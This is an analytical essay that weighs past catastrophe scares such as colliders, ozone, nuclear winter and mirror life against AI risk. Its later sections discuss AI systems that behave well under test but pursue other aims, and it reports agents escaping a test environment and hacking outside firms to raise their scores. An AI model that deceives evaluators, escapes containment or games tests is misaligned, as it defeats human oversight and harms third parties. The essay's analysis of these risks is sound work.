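The first version of Jaffe and colleagues' review put the risk of disaster at no more than one in 10,000 on its most cautious assumptions, and said that this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspects that they had misread the evidence from the Moon. On those assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster,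 the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a one in 10,000 risk.

Jaffe and colleagues removed the phrase after Kent criticised it. But Kent believes the government had approved the collider partly because of the first version, and he found no sign that Brookhaven asked for approval again.

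Kent also proposed much lower limits. British radiation policy asked operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of a serious accident until it was below one in a million per year, and such an accident might typically kill about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so a consistent limit on the risk of killing everyone would be 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent then included future lives. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, each for a century, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² per year.

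No safety report could show that a risk was this small. Even seven independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing, would leave a 10⁻²¹ chance that all of them failed. Kent expected people to call his limits utopian, but he replied that physicists could at least have lowered the bounds on the risk a good deal with more theoretical work and cautious early experiments. He also conceded that a collider might lead to discoveries that save many lives, which could justify some risk, although physicists had argued that the risk was negligible, not that it was worth taking.

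Some people at CERN and Brookhaven suggested comparing the risk with that of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent rejected this because an existing danger doesn't justify adding another, just as a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

### Assessors with a stake in the answer

Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in it to join the debate. Such experts are hard to find in particle physics. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* quotes CERN's claim that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. Giddings didn't work for CERN when he wrote the black hole paper with Mangano, but CERN had already approved a visiting post that he expected to take up.

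CERN also avoided giving numbers. Its chief science officer told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. When a colleague remarked that John Ellis had wisely not used the word "probability" in a 2008 talk on the LHC's safety, Ellis answered "Absolutely". CERN had a fair reason to avoid numbers, since people easily mistake an upper limit for an estimate. But no safety argument can fully support a claim of zero probability, because any argument might be wrong.

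The physicists would have died in the disaster too, so they had a strong reason not to hide a danger they knew about. This shared risk was less of a safeguard against dismissing an unlikely danger too quickly. *Judicial Review* advises courts to look at the assessors' culture and the complexity of their argument, because a long chain of judgements leaves more room for bias. This is sensible, but the simple argument from the Earth's survival had a gap that physicists could fill only with a much longer argument about white dwarfs.

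Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that publicity had made honest assessment harder. He described LA-602 as a real investigation and the RHIC review as public relations. LA-602 works through the physics before reaching a conclusion and states what it hasn't excluded, whereas the RHIC review opens with its conclusions in plain language and puts the mathematics in appendices. Although he wasn't afraid of the collider, Yudkowsky worried that scientists who admit any danger put their funding at risk, and he concluded that a frank assessment would have to stay secret for decades.

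Some of his readers made good objections. One thought that Teller and his colleagues could be candid because a military project would be funded anyway, so secrecy may not have been the cause of their candor. Another pointed out that a secret report can't help society decide which risks to take, and that people committed to a project are likely to be biased in private too. A third recommended Giddings and Mangano's paper, published that same month, as a much better treatment of black holes than the RHIC review.

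These objections are convincing. Kent found the mistakes in the RHIC review because he could read it, and they were then corrected, whereas outside physicists had to wait decades to check LA-602. LA-602 was candid, but it also came too late to affect the decision to hold the Trinity test.

### Would this reasoning forbid everything?

Kent's criticism fits a rule that the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price offers in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023): the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Price wrote the article after the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the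 actual risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

Price infers that someone who wants to set aside a catastrophic risk needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants others to examine it. He doesn't think *Nature* had such evidence about AI.

One objection is that anyone could then stop any project by claiming it might end the world. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over his money by promising an enormous but very unlikely reward. Price accepts this objection in general and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He adds that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

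Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way that dropping it could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This reasoning doesn't apply to colliders, because physicists had described how a strangelet could destroy the Earth. A fear with a stated mechanism deserves examination, which is usually much less of a burden than a ban. But this rule sets no point at which to stop examining, and critics such as Dudley and Plaga could always propose another mechanism. Price's answer therefore makes us depend on specialists again, this time to decide which fears deserve attention.

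### Assurances and warnings

The chance that an argument is wrong matters much less for a warning than for an assurance. Take a reported risk of 5 per cent, and suppose again that the argument behind it has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The overall risk falls only to 4.995 per cent, whereas the same assumptions raised the reported risk of one in a billion to about one in a million.

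The difference is even greater when the doubts are much heavier. If the argument is as likely to be wrong as right, the 5 per cent falls to about 2.5 per cent, but the one in a billion rises to one in 2,000, because one in a billion is so close to zero that almost any alternative is higher. Similarly, doubts about a warning that catastrophe is almost certain lower the estimate, because almost any alternative is lower.

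None of this shows that a particular estimate of 5 per cent is right, and a guessed number deserves little trust to begin with. But to lower the estimate from 5 per cent to one in a million, a critic would have to be at least 99.998 per cent sure that the argument behind it was wrong.

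## Are the reassuring cases a fair sample of catastrophe arguments?

A critic can appeal to history to dismiss a warning without finding the flaw in it. The critic argues that plausible arguments for catastrophe have failed before when specialists examined them, so a new one deserves a low probability from the start. This is called the base-rate argument because it relies on the base rate, which here means how often arguments of this kind turn out to be right.

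The strongest version also explains why catastrophe arguments should often fail. A general argument for catastrophe describes a process that could run out of control and leaves out most of what might stop it. When Teller raised his question, he left out the energy that hot air loses as X-rays, and the biologists who were worried early on left out how poorly a laboratory strain survives in the gut. Nobody could have found these obstacles by rereading the arguments. A new argument probably leaves out obstacles too, and its persuasiveness is weak evidence that it is right, since the earlier ones also persuaded clever people. If so, a critic can reasonably expect the new argument to be flawed before finding the flaw.

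Judging AI risk by past catastrophe fears requires a fair sample of those fears. The fears that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that particle colliders or recombinant DNA would cause a disaster, are unlikely to be a fair sample, because people usually cite them after learning how they turned out.

### Ozone

In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock reported that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were building up in the air. He wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, described one. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine attacks ozone, which shields the Earth's surface from most ultraviolet light:

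Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

For some years, further research made the danger from CFCs seem smaller. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. Then in May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third.

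The models had missed this because they included only reactions between gases. In those reactions, most of the chlorine ends up in two compounds that don't destroy ozone. But the Antarctic stratosphere gets so cold in winter that thin clouds form, and the two compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles, releasing chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine molecules, and much of the ozone disappears within weeks. A NASA satellite had recorded the loss, but the software flagged such low readings as probable errors. In 1987 scientists flew instruments into the region and found chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rising steeply where ozone fell. That September, governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs.

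Specialists therefore settled this case by confirming the fear. Few people thought ozone loss would kill everyone, so someone who counts only arguments for extinction can leave the case out. But it is still a problem for the strongest version of the base-rate argument, that closer study will uncover obstacles to the catastrophe, because studying ozone loss more closely uncovered a reaction that made the damage worse.

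*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that smog, acid rain, pesticides that build up in animals and chemicals that disrupt hormones followed the same pattern as ozone. In each case researchers identified a new way for a familiar material to do harm, often after it was already in wide use. People now remember these as pollution problems rather than as predictions that came true, which may be why they rarely appear in lists of past alarms.

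### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block nearly all sunlight and cool the land to between −15 and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which people began to call nuclear autumn. Thompson and Schneider considered the apocalyptic version of the claim very improbable.

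Someone listing failed catastrophe arguments that year might have included this one, although other large studies still expected severe cooling. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes how university scientists returned to the subject in 2007. They found that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the climate enough to harm harvests around the world. A war between the United States and Russia, even with far fewer weapons than they had in the 1980s, could cool the Earth as much as the last ice age did. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories have since disputed how severe the effects would be.

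Both groups broadly agree about what happens if a lot of soot reaches the stratosphere. Sunlight heats it, which keeps it aloft, and no rain falls there to wash it out, so it can stay for years. They disagree about how much soot would get that high, which depends on what a modern city contains, how much of it burns after a blast flattens it, and how much soot the rain removes on the way up.

Congress asked for an independent review, but the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) didn't settle the dispute. Its committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided ranking the existing studies. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of warheads, whereas its own largest scenario has 2,000. The committee considered climate models fairly reliable, but found that much less is known about the fires, the damage to ecosystems and how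 societies would respond. Uncertainty accumulates from step to step, and no single kind of specialist understands the whole sequence. A climate scientist, for example, can't correct a bad estimate of how much soot a burning suburb makes.

Ross emphasises that the two sides work for different institutions, and that the weapons laboratories benefit from a policy that makes nuclear weapons seem usable. In the 1980s the laboratories' best-known sceptic was Edward Teller, who had once asked whether a bomb would ignite the air. He argued that the climate effects of nuclear war were too uncertain to predict. His employer is a reason to check that claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim wrong, and forty years later the National Academies' committee also found large uncertainties. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

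### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror life would reverse both. Nobody has made a mirror cell, but chemists have made mirror proteins and pieces of mirror DNA, which last longer in the body than the natural versions because enzymes have trouble breaking them down.

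In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems could not properly recognise them. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack mirror bacteria. The researchers also published a 299-page technical analysis. Several of them had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds while doing this work, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Kate Adamala, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that the same properties that had attracted them to the field now made them fear it.

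The worry dates back to at least 1992, when a letter to *Science* said mirror life would have “built-in immunity” to attack from normal life. Smith (2025) quoted the letter in *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts that when a journalist asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they couldn't infect us. Church later signed the warning. The general argument was available for more than thirty years, but specialists became alarmed only when they worked through the immunology.

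Other specialists are less sure. At that workshop, in September 2025, some speakers thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism, and others wanted researchers to stop short of making a mirror ribosome, which builds proteins. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a wide range of opinion about how the immune system would respond, and one speaker judged that significant evidence for assessing the threat is missing. These are the views of individuals, since the workshop didn't try to reach a consensus. A fund advised by some of the people who had issued the warning asked for the workshop, so sceptical sponsors don't explain the mixed result.

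*Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), a preprint, uses models of competition for food and of the links between species to examine whether mirror organisms could establish themselves in nature. The modelling suggests that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild, according to Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* Mirror bacteria would struggle because most sugars and amino acids around them would have the wrong handedness.

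This resembles the argument that reassured biologists about K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli*, but it has weaknesses. Some bacteria live on carbon dioxide and sunlight, which have no handedness. *Microbial Primer*, a short scientific introduction to mirror bacteria, says the first ones will probably be fragile but that adding a missing ability would be much easier than building the cell. We also can't infer how an infection would develop inside a person from how bacteria compete for food in soil or seawater.

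Policy work has begun before this debate is settled. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life is growing. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend starting work early on laws and treaties, and expect countermeasures after a release to help less. The people who issued the warning know of nobody now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist.

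It is too early to count mirror life as a fear that specialists have confirmed, because the warning is less than two years old. Two years after Berg's committee published its letter on recombinant DNA, the rules on that research were at their strictest, and the meeting that did most to calm biologists was still a year away.

### Messages to extraterrestrials

The dispute over sending messages into space may never be settled the way physicists settled the nitrogen question. Supporters say extraterrestrials able to harm us could probably detect our ordinary radio signals anyway. Engineers can check part of that claim by calculating how far away a given receiver could pick up a television transmitter. But the main question is what unknown beings would want and be able to do, and nobody has training in that.

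Those involved have therefore argued mostly about who should decide whether to send messages to other stars. According to AI Impacts, a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics proposed in 2007 that a broadly representative international body should decide, but the proposal was never adopted. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. The most recent transmission AI Impacts found is from 2017. No harm has followed, but that is almost no evidence either way, because a reply from even a fairly near star could take decades.

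### How much can three cases prove?

Suppose we ignore these other cases and count only the three reassuring ones. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating an unknown chance from a short record. It assumes that every trial has the same chance of the event, and that before the first trial every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is

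(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If three feared technologies have caused no catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in five chance that the next one will. That is an alarming risk, and it would take 98 feared technologies without a catastrophe to bring it down to one in 100.

The one in five estimate isn't credible either, because the rule starts by giving an arbitrary new technology a one in two chance of catastrophe, which is absurdly high. If we instead start at one in 100, and hold that view as firmly as if we had already seen 98 safe trials, three more safe trials lower the estimate only to one in 103. Almost all the reassurance then comes from our starting estimate rather than from the three famous cases.

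The rule also wrongly treats the cases as repeated trials of the same process. The rate at which hot nitrogen loses energy has no bearing on bacteria. It also isn't clear what counts as a trial. Counting technologies gives three trials, but counting gene-cloning experiments gives hundreds of millions, and an estimated chance of less than one in 100 million. Adding the ozone case as a fourth technology, one that did cause the feared harm, gives (1 + 1) / (4 + 2), or one in three. None of these numbers is a good estimate of the risk from a new technology. They differ so much because the rule doesn't specify what to count as a trial or which cases to include.

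The fact that a catastrophe didn't happen also doesn't show that the argument for expecting it was wrong. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that the recombinant DNA and collider cases could be examples of good risk assessment, or of people who took a dangerous step and were lucky. The evidence from white dwarfs makes it hard to argue that colliders were dangerous and people were lucky.

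Precaution also distorts the record. If everyone agrees not to make mirror bacteria, they will cause no plague, and someone in 2070 may list mirror life among the fears that came to nothing, even if the danger was real.

### The selection effect

Only survivors can keep a record of past extinction scares. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this selection effect when estimating the risk from colliders, but it distorts the wider record too. If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets each ran three experiments, and each experiment had a one in ten chance of killing everyone on the planet, about 729 planets would still have inhabitants. If the chance were nine in ten, about one would. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would find three past experiments that killed nobody. The fact that all our past extinction scares were false alarms is therefore much weaker evidence of low risk than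 it looks.

Philosophers disagree about whether our survival is any evidence that the danger was small. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival might suggest that the danger was small, since far more planets survive when it is. Others reply that our survival can't be evidence either way, because we could only have found ourselves alive.

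Whichever side is right, the selection effect gives no reason to think that a particular technology is dangerous. It weakens only one kind of evidence for safety. The calculation that burning air loses energy faster than it gains it doesn't depend on anyone having survived a nuclear test, and neither do the feeding trials with K-12.

The effect is also much weaker for disasters that leave survivors. If an epidemic from a cloning laboratory had killed a million people, there would be records of it, so the lack of any is evidence that the risk was low. Igniting the atmosphere has no smaller version that people could survive and record.

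### When does scrutiny lower a fear?

In the three reassuring cases, specialists either found an obstacle to the feared process, as with burning air and K-12, or showed that similar events had already occurred in nature without catastrophe, as with cosmic rays.

Closer study increased the fears about ozone and mirror life because people had been relying on protections that were weaker than they thought. Chemists had assumed that two compounds would keep most of the chlorine away from ozone. Biologists such as Church had assumed that a mirror microbe couldn't infect us, but the researchers who looked closely came to doubt it. The base-rate argument is right that a general argument leaves out obstacles, but it can also leave out ways the harm could happen. Until someone works through the details, an outsider has little idea which kind of omission matters more.

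Knowing who raised a fear doesn't help much either in predicting how it will turn out. Specialists raised the fears about the atmosphere, recombinant DNA, ozone and mirror life, and those cases have gone differently. Whether specialists can test each step of the argument seems to matter more. They could for ozone once they had aircraft in the right place, but the dispute over nuclear winter continues because nobody can burn a modern city to measure the smoke.

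Even the direction in which expert opinion is moving can mislead, since estimates of ozone loss were still falling a year before Farman's paper.

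## Which features of the settled cases does AI risk share, and which does it lack?

People who compare AI with the settled cases tend to mention only the features that support their view. Those who doubt the danger can say that clever people have often predicted catastrophes nobody had ever seen, while those who fear it can say that the physicists had equations and AI researchers don't. The table below compares AI with the three settled cases on the same features.

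| Feature | Igniting the atmosphere | Particle colliders | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible steps, no observed catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irreversible outcome | Yes | Yes | Partly: nobody can recall a microbe that has spread | Yes, for extinction |
| Assessors with a stake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure from rivals | Strong, from the war | Weak | Moderate, between laboratories | Strong, between companies and countries |
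| Tested theory for the conditions in question | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Worst-case bound | Yes | Yes, for black holes physicists could calculate | No | No |
| Natural precedent | No sound one | Cosmic rays and white dwarfs | Gene exchange between species, but weaker | Human evolution, but contested |
| Small tests that carry over to full scale | Yes, measurements of nuclei | Partly | Yes, for one strain | Doubtful |
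| Hazard stays the same during study | Yes | Yes, until someone builds a stronger collider | Mostly | No |
| Hazard does not react to testing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| One defined event to rule out | Yes | Three | Several | Many, some without a clear beginning |

### What AI shares with the settled cases

All four fears depend on a chain of steps that nobody has seen completed. If an argument has five steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a 59 per cent chance. With 50 per cent at each step, it has a 3 per cent chance, and with 1 per cent, one in ten billion. Physicists thought every condition for a strangelet disaster was unlikely. The first step in the argument about AI is that companies build systems more capable than people at almost everything, which several are trying to do. An outsider can't tell from the similar form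 of the two chains whether the later steps for AI are closer to 90 per cent or 1 per cent.

The feared outcomes are also hard or impossible to reverse. In a letter that Nautilus quotes, Erwin Chargaff warned biologists of “the awesome irreversibility of what is being contemplated”. Engineers usually learn from failures, which would be impossible after one that left no survivors.

In the settled cases and in AI, the people assessing the risk had a stake in the answer. The physicists and biologists stood to gain from finding no danger, and they found little or none. According to AI Impacts, Paul Berg later said that the members of his 1974 committee had privately believed the experiments “probably had little or no risk”. Many people who build AI, by contrast, say their own work is dangerous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that AI companies have warned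 of extraordinary danger for years while their business became very lucrative.

AI companies' financial stake in their products makes both their warnings and their reassurances harder to interpret. A warning that costs the speaker money is usually more believable than a reassurance that earns it. But a warning can also advertise how powerful a product is, and companies may not act on what they say. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they support in public, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

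Pressure from rivals was strongest in the atomic bomb project. Even so, Arthur Compton reportedly said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In 1974, biologists competing for discoveries all stopped the experiments that Berg's committee had listed.

AI companies say they can't do the same alone. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, whose signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down first. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Rivalry affects what people would do if they found a danger, though it doesn't make the danger any more real.

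### Theory and worst-case bounds

A nitrogen nucleus behaves the same way in a laboratory accelerator as in a nuclear fireball, so physicists could use accelerator measurements to predict what would happen in the fireball. Their theory had already passed tests in similar conditions. The collider physicists were in a weaker position because nobody had tested gravity at the distances that mattered. The biologists had no such theory, and neither do AI researchers.

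Nate Soares objected to the mild wording of the “Pacing the Frontier” statement by comparing AI with a bridge. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison works as an argument for caution, but it describes what the experts know less well. Bridge engineers share a tested theory, so they would take such a disagreement to mean that someone had made a mistake. AI researchers can disagree that widely without anyone having made an identifiable mistake.

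AI researchers have formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a system's performance to its size and the computing power and data used in its training. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes a "forecastability test", under which AI is still developing like an ordinary technology as long as simple formulas of this kind keep predicting its performance. But a formula that predicts performance may not predict harm. It might predict a new model's test scores without predicting what the model will do with its abilities. Similarly, at Castle Bravo, even a correct forecast of the explosion's size would not have shown where the fallout would go.

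A worst-case bound works only if something still limits the harm under the most dangerous assumptions. When physicists considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, that limit was the energy hot air loses through radiation. If we make the most dangerous assumption at every step of the argument about AI, we conclude that it causes extinction, just as the biologists of 1975 would have concluded that their work would cause a plague. The laws of physics limit what an AI system could do, since it can't use energy it doesn't have, but they would still allow it to kill everyone.

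The lack of a bound also makes it misleading to compare the numbers directly. The physicists got their limits by counting collisions and stars, whereas the estimates for AI are personal judgements. AI researchers' typical estimates of a catastrophe, at several per cent, are thousands of times higher than Compton's three in a million and many millions of times higher than most of the collider bounds, but this gap does not show that AI is far more dangerous. The few suggested limits on acceptable risk call for the same caution. AI Impacts quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that his limit might be as high as 2 per cent if AI answered humanity's greatest questions. That would mean about 160 million expected deaths, which he was weighing against an equally speculative benefit.

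### Is human evolution a natural precedent?

A natural precedent is reassuring if the feared process has happened many times, if it was at least as intense as in the new technology, and if we would have noticed a disaster. The evidence from white dwarfs meets all three conditions. For AI, the closest candidate is human evolution, the only time we know of that something far better at planning than everything around it appeared on Earth.

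Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky use evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for most of our history the desires it produced served that purpose. Once people became clever enough, they invented contraception. Strong selection for one result therefore produced minds that want something else. Training might likewise produce an AI system that behaves as its makers wish during training but pursues other aims once it has more options.

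The fate of other species is not very reassuring either. Several other human species were alive 100,000 years ago, and ours is the only one left. Scientists disagree about how much our ancestors contributed to these extinctions. Many animal species also died out after people reached their islands and continents, usually because people wanted food or land rather than because they hated the animals.

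Critics answer that natural selection is a poor model of training. It acts on genes, which only loosely determine what a person grows up to want, and nobody was supervising it. AI developers adjust the system itself, test it and retrain it when they dislike the result. Critics also argue that humans haven't strayed as far from natural selection's target as the contraception example suggests, since there are more than eight billion of us and most people still care a great deal about their children.

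These differences are real, but not all of them are reassuring. Developers can't directly specify a system's aims, so they reward its behaviour instead. A system with the wrong aims might still behave well while developers are watching, whereas evolution had no supervisor that organisms could deceive.

Evolution happened only once, so neither side can use it the way physicists used cosmic rays. A single case can refute a general claim, such as that a mind always wants what its training rewarded, but we can't use it to estimate how often training goes wrong. If we treat evolution as a precedent for the arrival of a more capable kind of mind, it gives no general assurance that the less capable will be safe.

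### A hazard that changes and may react

After the Trinity test, people revived the fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the air or sea, for underwater tests, for hydrogen bombs and again in 1975. It is therefore wrong to contrast AI risk with the nuclear case on the grounds that Trinity ended the nuclear worry, while every new AI system raises the worry about AI again. The difference is that nobody has a result that covers every possible AI system, as physicists eventually had for bombs. Their result covered every possible bomb because it depended on the properties of air and seawater, which stayed the same however long the physicists took to find the answer.

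The systems are also changing quickly. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that new models arriving every couple of weeks would significantly raise the consequences of misuse and misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers didn't intend). A safety study that takes a year may therefore describe a system nobody uses any more. The biologists didn't have this problem because laboratories went on using K-12, the weakened strain of *E. coli*, while others studied it.

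Small tests are less informative about AI for a similar reason. The K-12 that volunteers swallowed was the same organism that biologists used in their experiments. But a weak AI system may obey its users only because it has no effective way to disobey, and a stronger one might have a way. Soares argued in 2015 that nobody can predict a much cleverer system's actions in detail without being as clever as the system. People may still be able to predict the outcome, as a chess beginner can predict that a champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves. They most need to know what a cleverer system is trying to achieve, and tests of weaker systems may not reveal that.

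There is a further problem if a system can tell that someone is testing it. Suppose one in five systems of some kind is dangerous, and a test catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and passes all the safe ones. If a system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20 per cent to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8)

or about 1.2 per cent. A second test that is just as good, and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, would lower it to about 0.06 per cent. But if dangerous systems recognise tests and always behave well in them, the chance stays at 20 per cent however many tests they pass.

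Real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. When he signed the “Pacing the Frontier” statement, Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it “will keep behaving well when it matters”. A gut bacterium can evolve, but it doesn't become harmless when a biologist observes it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked outside companies while trying to score higher on the test.

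### No single event to rule out

Teller asked about one kind of event, a fusion reaction spreading through the air, and the Brookhaven committee considered three. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe from AI as “a family of endpoints” and considers the risk separately for each pathway. This is a sensible way to make the problem manageable, but the results cover only the pathways examined. If specialists showed that each of ten routes to extinction had less than a one in a million chance, the total for those ten would be below one in 100,000, but this would put no limit on the probability of an eleventh route they hadn't examined.

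Some versions of the fear describe a gradual process rather than a distinct event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts older accounts, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer ones of gradual disempowerment, in which AI slowly erodes the economic and political systems that people depend on and makes collapse more likely. The paper criticises two of the gradual accounts for their treatment of mechanisms, so not everyone who says the argument about AI lacks detail dismisses it.

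The biologists had a similar difficulty, and they partly solved it by narrowing the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. Their critics objected to what this left out. AI researchers can narrow their question too, for instance by asking whether a particular system could help someone make a lethal virus, but answering that would leave the general argument open.

### The optimists' strongest case

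Optimists can reasonably say that the argument for AI risk is at the same stage as Teller's first worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, before anyone had calculated how much energy the hot air would lose. On this view, the argument covers what a very capable system would gain from planning well but omits most of the obstacles it would face.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have done the most to describe what those obstacles might be. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with earlier inventions that took a long time to change how people live. It counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so “normal” doesn't mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor object to utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as “akin to a separate species” (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

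Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor that helps programmers. People adopt the products and eventually change how they work. Each stage has its own pace. Narayanan also stresses the gap between models and products, because we can't tell from testing a model whether a product built on it will be useful.

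If this is right, a sudden jump in ability would not produce a sudden jump in effects. "AGI is not a milestone", a May 2025 follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, argues more directly that no threshold of ability leads to sudden impacts, even the one people call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aalborg University, which assigns the original essay in a course on AI policy, summarises its claim as one of gradual change over decades, during which existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. People could see and correct errors while they were still small. The outline reprinted in Stephens's post on the essay recommends resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

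This argument is stronger than the claim that doomsday arguments always fail, because it identifies things that might slow a catastrophe down. It is also stronger than some earlier arguments, such as one the AI researcher Richard Loosemore made in 2015. He called the doomsday scenarios logically incoherent and argued that an AI unstable enough to fit them could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. That may be true of a system that badly misunderstands its instructions, but it doesn't apply to one that understands them and pursues a different goal.

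One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow adoption protects people only from products. The agents that OpenAI lost control of in July 2026 were still in testing, so slow adoption by customers couldn't have stopped them. AI companies also use their own systems to do research, and can adopt them much faster than a hospital or a bank can.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared this use of AI to improve AI with a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The comparison shows what a calculation would have to include. Suppose one improvement in AI lets the system find another that is r times as large, which leads to another r times as large again, and so on. If r is less than 1, the improvements shrink, and their total is

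1 / (1 − r)

times the first one. That is twice the first improvement if r is 0.5 and ten times if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, nothing in the process itself brings it to an end. The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, together with the growing difficulty of the research, might keep r well below 1. But nobody has measured it, and the signatories of “Pacing the Frontier” admitted that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. Even a measured r would settle only one step, because a tenfold improvement might be dangerous and an unlimited one might not be.

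The claim that people can correct errors later also has a well-known difficulty. Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a dilemma that the historian David Collingridge identified in 1980. While a technology is new, people don't know enough about its harms to control it. By the time they do, many people depend on the technology and resist controls. Parson thinks the record is better than this suggests, since governments did eventually clean up cars after allowing millions of dirty ones on the road. He adds that this counts as success only if there are no sudden collapses or irreversible damage in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples are persuasive for gradual, reversible harms. The two sides disagree about whether AI could cause sudden or irreversible ones.

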